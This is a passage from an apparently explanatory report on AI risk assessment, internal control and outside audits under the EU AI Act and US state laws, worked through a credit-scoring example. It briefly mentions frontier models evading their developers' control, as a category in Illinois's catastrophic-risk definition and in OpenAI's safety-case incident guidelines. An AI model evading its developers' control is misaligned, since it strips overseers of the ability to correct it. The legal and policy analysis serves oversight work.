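The weak point is the transfer of information between them. The technical file must give accuracy for particular groups, but that file is for authorities and notified bodies. The bank is entitled to the instructions for use, which have to include performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If the vendor decides it is not appropriate, the bank will not have the 2% figure it needs to calculate the 160. A careful bank would require the vendor to supply group performance figures in the purchase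 contract.

### When someone else becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a system that it did not build, and then it owes the Article 9 assessment too. This happens in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

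If the bank sold the vendor's model to smaller banks under its own brand, for example, the bank would become the provider. The vendor would stop being the provider of that specific system, although a contract between them could divide the work differently.

The new provider then has to document a system whose development it never saw. The original Act already required the first provider to cooperate and to supply necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The amendment specifies that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The first provider may still protect its trade secrets, so the two companies could argue over how much of the training data the bank may see.

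The first provider doesn't have to hand over documents if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The vendor can't use this exception, because its model was high-risk from the start, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can. An employer that used such an agent for hiring might then have to write a full risk assessment without any right to the documents it needs. This is hard on the employer but fair to the developer, which ruled out the use and may never have tested for it. In practice, the employer would have to buy a tool made for hiring.

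Article 25 also covers suppliers of components. If the vendor built its credit model on another company's general-purpose model, the two companies would need a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads an open general-purpose model therefore still seems to need a written agreement, and it isn't obvious how it would get one from a developer it has never dealt with. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, but these would help only if the developer is willing to sign.

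### What American laws require instead

California's privacy regulations are the closest American equivalent. If a landlord's business is large enough to be covered, a landlord who uses a model to screen tenants must describe the specific purpose, the categories of personal information, the tool's logic, assumptions and limitations, and how the output affects the decision. The assessment must also set out the benefits, the safeguards, and the negative effects on consumers' privacy, which can include discrimination and economic harm. Its stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh the benefits to consumers, the business and the public.

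Unlike the EU's approach, this one counts benefits. Article 9 has no step in which the vendor weighs the bank's profits, or cheaper loans for most customers, against the harm to immigrants. A Californian business can include both. This lets the business be more honest about why anyone uses the system, but it also lets a large benefit for many people outweigh a serious harm to a few.

Colorado no longer requires a risk assessment. Its 2024 law would have required an impact assessment that analyzed foreseeable discrimination and described the steps taken against it. The replacement law requires developers to document known limitations, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely or severe the resulting harm is.

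The frontier laws cover much rarer and larger harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, limits catastrophic risk to incidents in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
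- evades the control of its developer or user

This leaves a gap for harmful uses that a person oversees. If a criminal closely directs a model through a cyberattack on a hospital network, the attack has human oversight, so it probably falls outside the definition even if it injures many patients.

Illinois law will require a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten topics. These include its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the risks of using its own models internally, and the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds itself. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

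One document can serve several jurisdictions. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 and systemic risk under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and calls both "systemic". This avoids duplication, but readers have to work out which commitments apply to which law.

Illinois developers will also have to comply with the frameworks they write, so vague frameworks create few duties. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what such frameworks commit companies to by rating those of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Checking a framework against a list of topics like the one in Illinois can show that it discusses each of these, but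 not whether it commits the company to anything specific.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A risk assessment can be a list of hazards and the measures against them, but a safety case must also explain why those measures are enough.

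For the credit model, the main claim might be that the bank does not unfairly refuse loans to recent immigrants. This could rest on two smaller claims: that the model wrongly rejects no more than 2% of them, and that loan officers catch at least half of those errors. Test results would support the first claim. If the only evidence for the second was a training manual, a reviewer could see straight away that the second claim was not adequately supported.

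The safety case comes from industries in which one failure can kill many people. Britain used it for nuclear plants and extended it to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Offshore operators had to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before they could run an installation.

Safety cases can also go badly wrong. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and treated the work as paperwork. The same could easily happen with AI if the company writing the safety case has already set a release date.

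In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, without structured safety documentation. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

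OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards that could provide evidence for a safety case: isolated environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

Safety cases for training would cover earlier stages than Article 9, which in practice focuses on preparing a system for the market. But OpenAI would both write the argument and decide whether to accept it, whereas a North Sea operator had to convince a regulator. The frontier laws could narrow that difference somewhat, because if OpenAI wrote a duty to prepare safety cases into its published framework, Illinois could enforce that duty from 2028. Illinois still could not reject a safety case just because its argument was weak.

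### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

Critics object that harm to people's rights can't be scored like a mechanical failure. There is no unit for measuring the harm of being refused a loan because of where you come from, and allowing a company to violate a right 160 times a year seems inconsistent with calling it a right. Irigoyen and colleagues make a related point about AI risks in general, which they call abstract, multidimensional, and dependent on context and on how one defines risk.

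I think the objection is right about severity and mostly wrong about probability.

Given suitable data, the vendor can count wrong refusals and compare the rates for different groups. But it can't convert an unfair refusal into points and offset them against points earned for good cybersecurity. Article 9 doesn't allow such offsetting anyway, since the remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall.

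Canada does score rights-related risks, but it uses the scores to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a questionnaire of 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation that federal bodies must complete before they automate decisions about people. The answers place a system on one of four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, while the highest, for decisions such as parole, requires outside peer review and a human who can override the system. A rough score is good enough for setting the level of scrutiny, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that 160 wrong refusals are acceptable.

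The lack of a legal limit is a more serious problem. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but sets no level or method, and under internal control the provider makes that judgement first. California lets the business weigh the risks and benefits, and Illinois lets the developer set the thresholds. Physical safety has firmer reference points. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is generally intolerable.

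There are decent reasons not to set a single maximum error rate in the AI Act. The same rate could be tolerable in a tool that sorts benefit claims for a second look but disastrous in one that prioritises emergency calls. A vendor might also treat a legal maximum of 2% as a target and stop there when it could reach 1%.

But without any limit, two vendors with identical models can reach opposite conclusions, and the less cautious one gets to market sooner. Existing law slightly narrows what vendors can accept. EU equality law prohibits practices that put people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage unless the practices are objectively justified, so a vendor's assessment can't make unlawful discrimination acceptable. The duty to fix test thresholds in advance also helps, because an inspector can see whether the vendor set its limit at 1% and raised it after the model scored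 2%.

Standards bodies could go further without choosing one number for every use. They could require the vendor to compare its model with the realistic alternatives, such as the bank's previous scorecard or a version trained on more data, and to justify any remaining gap between groups. A model that wrongly refuses 2% of recent immigrants is a large improvement if the old scorecard wrongly refused 5%, but it is hard to defend if another version could easily get to 1%.

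## How companies verify their own systems

Annex VI of the AI Act sets out the internal control procedure. Under it, no outside body examines the vendor's credit model before the bank starts using it, and no authority has to approve it.

### Internal control step by step

Annex VI requires three checks, after which the provider signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system is the set of written policies and procedures by which a company develops, tests and monitors its AI. Article 17 lists 13 elements, including test procedures, data management, incident reporting and a statement of who is responsible for what. The vendor would check, for example, that it has a working procedure for approving new versions of the model.
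2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring after release, match the documentation. If the file states that the developers removed postcodes from the training data, someone has to confirm that they did.
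4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which names any harmonised standards it used and states that the provider takes sole responsibility. It must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years.
5. It attaches the CE mark. For software this can be a digital mark that the buyer sees in the interface.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system, and the results are already in the technical file by the time someone examines it. Annex VI does not require any new tests, so an employee could complete internal control without running the model. Annex VI also does not require this employee to be independent of the team that built the model.

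The European Union's 2026 amendment reduces the work for smaller companies. Article 17 already let providers scale their quality management to their size, and the amendment now specifically mentions small and mid-sized firms. It also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified way of complying that was previously limited to microenterprises. Companies of every size must meet the same required level of protection.

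### Why almost every listed use takes this route

Of the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside certifier. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside checks "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while these uses pose different kinds of risk.

That is a reasonable argument for waiting, but the vendor may still lack an established method for testing whether its model is fair to recent immigrants. Harmonised standards are supposed to give providers such a method.

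### What a harmonised standard does for the vendor

If a provider has followed a harmonised standard, an authority that thinks the system breaks a requirement covered by the standard has to show why. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. Standards are voluntary, so the provider can meet a requirement in another way, but it then has to describe its solution in the technical file and defend it if an inspector asks.

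A standard has this effect only once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, submits the reference for publication. This took three months for the quality management standard, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the reference appeared on 14 October.

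EN 18286 supports only Article 17, so a vendor that follows it gets a presumption of conformity for the first of the three checks in Annex VI, but not for its model's accuracy or bias. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstated the effect on vendors when it announced that the standard "changes everything". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption, because the Commission has not referenced that standard under the Act.

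### Where the standards stand

The table below draws mainly on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's government published in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development, July 2026 |
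| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Submitted to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | In development, July 2026 |

It is hard to tell which standard will cover accuracy, which is where the vendor most needs help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses drafts from January 2026, in which the second part of prEN 18229 covered accuracy and robustness. The Luxembourg list divides prEN 18229 into three parts and mentions accuracy in none of them. ISO/IEC 4213, a separate international standard on measuring the performance of classification systems, would suit a credit model, but its new edition was also unfinished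 in July.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed standards if the public enquiry is positive. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six drafts and that the target for finishing was the last quarter of 2026. The cybersecurity draft will probably miss that target, since a retailer's catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027.

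If a standard skips the final vote, the standards bodies will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a bank or a consumer group spots a serious flaw in the bias standard during the enquiry, the first edition could still contain it. The Commission could then refuse to reference the standard, but that would leave vendors without one for even longer.

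Who writes the standards also matters more when companies check themselves, because a company that helps draft a standard can influence the test it later applies to its own systems. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the EU's ombudsman about how open and inclusive the drafting process is. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

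### How much a clean test proves

Even with a complete set of standards, the vendor would still have a statistical problem. It wants to know how often the payslip reader it sells with the credit model gets an income badly wrong. It runs the reader on *n* payslips whose correct incomes it knows and finds no such error.

This doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the tool fails on a share *p* of all payslips, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

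(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the vendor can put the failure rate below 1%, after 3,000 below 0.1%, and after about 30,000 below 1 in 10,000. Even with that last bound, the bank could be misreading up to ten of its 100,000 applicants' payslips a year. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

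A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The vendor could instead fix the fault, but the earlier successes would then have come from an old version of the tool, and the fix may have broken something else. The trials also have to be independent. Running the same 300 payslips a hundred times still tests only 300 payslips, and 30,000 payslips from one employer may all share one layout.

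The credit model makes mistakes too often for the rule of three to apply, so the vendor has to estimate its error rate instead. Suppose the improved model wrongly refuses 20 out of 1,000 recent immigrants in a test. The estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The bank has 8,000 such applicants a year, so the model could wrongly refuse about 100 to 250 of them. If the vendor set its limit at 2%, it can't tell from this test whether the model meets it.

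### Small groups need large samples

Recent immigrants make up 8% of the bank's applicants, so a random sample of 30,000 payslips would contain about 2,400 of theirs. If the reader made no serious error on any of them, the bound for recent immigrants would be 3/2,400, or 1 in 800. The vendor could truthfully report a bound of 1 in 10,000 for all applicants while knowing far less about the group most at risk.

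To reach 1 in 10,000 for immigrants, the vendor needs 30,000 of their payslips. A random sample would have to include 375,000 applicants, nearly four years of applications at this bank. Collecting immigrants' payslips separately would avoid testing the other 345,000 applicants, but the bank receives only 8,000 payslips from immigrants a year, so the vendor would need data from several banks. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, such as immigrants under 25, a random sample would have to include three million applicants.

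Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the vendor compares 20 groups with the average, each at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one apparent difference even if the model treats everyone alike. A vendor can also report only the comparisons that came out well, which is one reason to choose the groups before testing.

### Comparing approval rates

The simplest fairness test compares approval rates, so it needs no information about who would have repaid. Suppose the bank approves 45% of recent immigrants and 60% of other applicants. Dividing 45 by 60 gives 0.75, so recent immigrants are approved at three-quarters the rate of other applicants.

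In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that compared each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. They generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's hiring-audit law uses ratios of the same kind. The AI Act sets no threshold for such ratios.

With enough data, the ratio establishes that outcomes differ between the groups. If the vendor had tested only 100 applicants from each group, the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.57 to 0.98. A full year of the bank's applications narrows that range to 0.73–0.77, so chance does not explain the gap.

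The ratio doesn't show why outcomes differ. For example, the bank might approve 70% of small loans and 30% of large ones, regardless of who applies. If 75% of other applicants but only 37.5% of immigrants wanted a small loan, the bank would approve 60% of other applicants and 45% of immigrants overall. It would be treating the two groups alike for each type of loan, although it might still have to justify being so strict about large ones.

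The ratio also doesn't measure mistakes. At a 45% approval rate, the bank approves 3,600 of its 8,000 immigrant applicants, 1,200 fewer than it would at 60%. But the original model, before the vendor added rent payments to its data, wrongly refused only 320 immigrants. If the bank approved those 320 and the 680 non-immigrants the model wrongly refused, the ratio would rise only to 0.81.

A ratio of 1 can also hide mistakes. The bank could raise its approval rate for immigrants to 60% by lending to people who can't repay, while still refusing some who can. The ratio would then be 1, but both groups of immigrants would be worse off.

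The vendor therefore also has to report error rates for each group, and it usually can't make all of them equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when two groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, an imperfect yes-or-no prediction that is equally reliable for both cannot also have equal rates of both kinds of error. If a smaller share of immigrants than of other applicants would repay, the vendor could make approval an equally good sign of repayment in both groups, or give both groups the same rates of wrong refusals and wrong approvals, but not both. More testing can't settle which to choose, because that is a judgement about fairness.

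### When future cases differ from the test

All these calculations assume that future applicants resemble those in the test. Suppose a large payroll company introduces a new payslip layout, and 5% of the bank's applicants start submitting it. If the reader fails on a tenth of those payslips, the bank will misread 500 a year, even though the vendor correctly calculated a bound of ten. Another 30,000 clean trials on the old layouts would not have revealed the problem.

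Credit models have a version of this problem from the start. Old loan files show repayment only for applicants the bank accepted. Testing for wrong refusals requires knowing how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody knows. The vendor can extrapolate from similar applicants who got loans, or check whether refused applicants later repaid another lender. The best evidence would come from a bank that approved a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off, but the bank would lose money on some of those loans.

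Developers can also make a test less reliable by using it repeatedly. If the vendor adjusts the model after each run until it passes, the model may fit those files better than it fits new applicants. The remedy is to set aside files that the developers never see and use them once, at the end. Under internal control, it is up to the vendor to do this.

Some tests target this weakness directly. For robustness, Buscemi and colleagues list checks that include stress testing with extreme cases, deliberately introducing faults, and confirming that the provider can detect changes in incoming data. For example, the vendor could run its model on applications from a past recession. Such tests help with changes that someone has anticipated.

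AI agents are harder to test than credit models because they choose their own sequence of actions, so no sample of tasks represents everything they might do. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. If they are right, a provider's declaration of conformity for such an agent is false, no matter how many tests the agent has passed.

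### The case against self-checking

A vendor that finds a serious fault in its own model has to delay the release and pay for the repair, but it may avoid both by not looking very hard. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A vendor decides how easy its system will be to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and the vendor pays a penalty only if evidence of harm emerges.

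In the model, the vendor makes its system only as auditable as the customer's purchasing rules require, because further openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. The vendor also does too little about harm when evidence is scarce. Customers who can't easily switch vendors make this worse, because they gain less from finding a fault and so monitor less.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it only to 37%. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27%, and adding strong audit rights brings it to zero. The size of these effects depends on numbers they chose for illustration, and the vendor in their model doesn't care about its reputation beyond the minimum needed to make a sale. But the direction of the effects is plausible for the credit model, because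 a bank that has built its lending process around one vendor's scores will be reluctant to look for reasons to replace them.

The best-known real case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

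The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the aircraft's tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. The third check in Annex VI is meant to catch this kind of mismatch between a system and its documentation, and under internal control the company performs that check itself.

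A 2020 congressional investigation also revealed an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who did delegated work, 39% reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The employee who signs off the vendor's credit model could easily be in the same position.

Internal control gives providers more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA chose which tasks to delegate and could take them back, whereas no authority helps assess the credit model before release. Two crashes also exposed Boeing's errors, but nobody investigates when an immigrant with a short credit history doesn't get a loan. However, the Boeing case does not show that an outside check would have been enough. FAA staff did review parts of the work, and an independent checker who relied on the outdated assessment could also have missed the danger.

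### The case for self-checking

The vendor knows things that an outsider would need months to learn. It has the training data, the versions it rejected and the records of what went wrong in each. For example, a developer may remember that the model started to misjudge immigrants after a data source changed. An outsider testing only the finished model would have to discover this independently.

Self-checking is also faster. If interest rates jump, the vendor may want to retrain its model within weeks. If it had to wait three months for an outside body, the bank would have to keep using a model known to be outdated, which would wrongly refuse some people in the meantime. The US Congress seems to have accepted this kind of argument even after the 737 MAX crashes. Its 2020 reform kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the work and banned interference with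 them.

The third argument is that a provider can't pass responsibility to someone else. It signs the declaration under its sole responsibility, and if the system does not comply, an authority can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

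How well the fine deters a vendor depends on the vendor's size and chance of being caught. Suppose that proper testing of the credit model costs €300,000. A vendor with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so testing pays for itself if skipping it carries more than a 2% chance of that fine. But for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A vendor with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000, so the chance would have to exceed 50% for testing to pay for itself. Losing customers or being ordered to withdraw the model might deter such a vendor more than the fine, but those also depend on someone finding the problem.

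The arguments from knowledge and speed are good reasons to have the vendor do the testing, but weaker reasons for letting nobody else see the results before release. The purchase contract could give the bank the vendor's error rates for each group and the right to check them by running the model on its own loan files.

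## When an outside body has to check

The AI Act requires an outside check before release only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In the United States, Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers, and the auditor will not certify that a model is safe.

### Which systems need a notified body

Suppose a company sells cameras that recognise banned football fans at stadium gates. This is a biometric system, so under Article 43 the company may use internal control only if it has followed harmonised standards for all the Act's requirements on the system itself, from risk management to cybersecurity. Where standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications" for companies to follow instead. If neither exists, or the company has followed only part of a standard, a notified body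 has to check the system.

The camera company currently has to use a notified body because EN 18286 covers only quality management. Unless the other standards or common specifications are ready by 2 December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need one. Late standards therefore hinder the camera company more than the credit vendor, which can still sell its model without an outside check.

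The camera company can choose its notified body, unless it sells to police, immigration or asylum authorities. In that case, the checking is done by the market surveillance authority, which will often be the national data protection authority.

Whether AI in a regulated product needs an outside check depends on the law covering that product. For example, the notified body that checks tumour-detection software under EU medical device law will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, adds the provider's quality management system to what the body must examine.

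Some product laws, including EU toy law, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that makers of toys containing high-risk AI can still use this option, but only if they have also followed standards or common specifications for every AI Act requirement on the system. A toymaker that followed all the toy standards but only some of the AI ones would still need an outside check.

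When a product also has a listed use, as with a medical device that reads patients' emotions from their faces, its provider follows the product procedure.

The Commission could extend outside checks to credit scoring or hiring without new legislation, unless the Parliament or the member states objected. It would first have to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

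### What a notified body does

Annex VII sets out the procedure for biometric systems, and most of it also applies to AI in products. For the stadium cameras, it would go like this:

1. The company sends the notified body its technical file and quality management documents, and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
2. The body audits the quality management system against Article 17. Here the company benefits from having followed EN 18286.
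3. The body examines the technical file. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must run suitable ones itself.
4. Where it needs them, the body gets full access to the data that the company used to train, validate and test the system, if appropriate through a remote connection.
5. The body can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons.
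6. The body issues a certificate or explains in detail why it refuses. If the training data was at fault, the company must retrain the system before applying again.
7. The body audits the quality management system periodically. It can visit the company's premises and test the certified system again.

A certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a product, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. The company still signs a declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the system. If the system fails, the company can't quietly try a more lenient body, because notified bodies must tell each other about the certificates they refuse.

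The main advantage over internal control is that someone outside the company can demand evidence. Suppose the company reports that its cameras wrongly match 0.1% of the people they scan, which would mean 40 false alarms in a crowd of 40,000. The notified body can ask whether the rate is higher for fans with dark skin and look at the photographs in the test set. If few of the photographs show people with dark skin, the body can require another test.

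Annex VII does not guarantee that anyone outside the company tests the system. If the certifying body finds the company's test reports convincing, it may issue a certificate without running its own tests. It would then be relying on the company to have described its tests honestly, much as an inspector would under internal control, although the certifying body can examine the underlying data before the system goes on sale.

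### How a body gets designated

An authority in the outside body's country has to designate it, and the designation covers only specified types of system. The amendment lists these types as codes in a new Annex XIV. Eleven codes are for product laws and three are for biometric systems (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition). Another eight are for the underlying technology, such as structured data, images, generative AI, and emerging technologies including agents. A body that wanted to certify tumour-detection software would presumably need the codes for medical devices and images.

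There is no code for credit scoring, so the vendor couldn't get an AI Act certificate even if it wanted one. It could hire the same firm for an ordinary audit, but the result would have no special status under the Act. If the Commission extended outside checks to credit scoring, it would also have to add a code, and bodies would need time to qualify for it.

Two changes should make designation quicker. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the product law offers such a procedure. A body already designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act to cover them all.

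Bodies designated under product laws can also check AI requirements before they have an AI Act designation, if their earlier designation process examined their independence, integrity and AI expertise. They must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, but the amendment is unclear about what they may do while they wait for an answer. The preamble limits the interim power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, whereas the article gives no end date.

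If the preamble is right, a body that applied at the last moment might be unable to certify anything when the product rules start on 2 August 2028. Its national authority would have about six months to prevent this.

Outside checks can fall behind, as they did for medical devices. The EU's stricter medical device regulation began to apply in 2021, and existing notified bodies had to qualify again under it. They could not process certificates fast enough, so in 2023 legislators extended the deadlines for many older devices, some to the end of 2028. Makers of medical AI will depend on many of the same bodies.

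### When the AI Office is responsible

Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for outside checks when a system's provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, if the developer of a general-purpose model used it to build an emotion-recognition tool for shops, it would apply to the Commission for the check instead of choosing a notified body.

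The Commission must then give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer pays this body directly, but the Commission can take the work away at once if the body does it badly, so the body has a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the developer.

The rule will probably apply to few systems. Among systems that developers build on their own models, it excludes AI related to regulated products, which leaves only biometric systems. A hiring tool that a developer built on its own model would still go through internal control, although the AI Office would supervise it after release.

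### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois Act. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to meet this requirement. Section 10 requires the developer to publish a framework, report on new models, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

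The Illinois Act lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of a model, so the auditor may have to negotiate for either.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have the power to do their job. The auditor lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and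 a redacted copy of the report.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to delay the release of any model that scores above 70%. An auditor could find that the developer skipped the test for one model, or released another that scored 75%. The state attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But if the developer released a model that scored 69%, the auditor would have no deviation to report, even if most experts considered 40% dangerous.

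The audit also leaves out duties in other parts of the Act. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but this duty is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident. The auditor would still see some of this work, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and handles incidents.

A clean report would show, roughly, that a developer kept its promises. This is useful because outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing whether a company ran the tests it describes. But a cautious developer with a demanding framework could get a worse report than a careless one with a vague framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

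### California's voluntary verifiers

California is setting up a system for designating outside verifiers, but companies do not have to use them. Its governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

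The law covers any kind of AI, so an IVO could assess the vendor's credit model or a frontier model. But the law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

The main incentive to get an audit is its value as evidence in court. If a rejected loan applicant in California sued the vendor, an audit of the model to a standard identified under the law would be relevant but not conclusive. The vendor could argue that the audit shows it took care, and the applicant could reply that the auditor never tested the model on recent immigrants. Oddly, the provision does not explicitly require the auditor to be an IVO.

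An earlier version offered companies much more. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies designated by the state would have certified models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law is better for people who are harmed, but it gives companies a much weaker reason to pay for an audit.

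### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter of 25 August. It welcomed amendments made the day before, which removed a proposed state AI safety commission and made clear that audits were voluntary. But it considered the bill premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside check or what the checker should examine. For high-risk uses, it preferred a requirement that companies run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments.

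Legislators can hardly require outside checks before qualified checkers exist, and firms have little reason to qualify as checkers until the law requires checks. Designating some checkers first, without forcing anyone to use them, is a fairly easy way to solve this problem.

The Alliance's concern about quality is stronger. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have assessed an AI system before, to hold accreditation from a recognised body, or to have had its methods independently validated. A state designation could make a weak auditor look credible to customers and courts. The agency can still require all of this, so the value of a designation will depend on the criteria the agency writes by 2028. The Alliance also worried that California would diverge from international standards. The law requires the agency to align with existing ones only "to the extent practicable".

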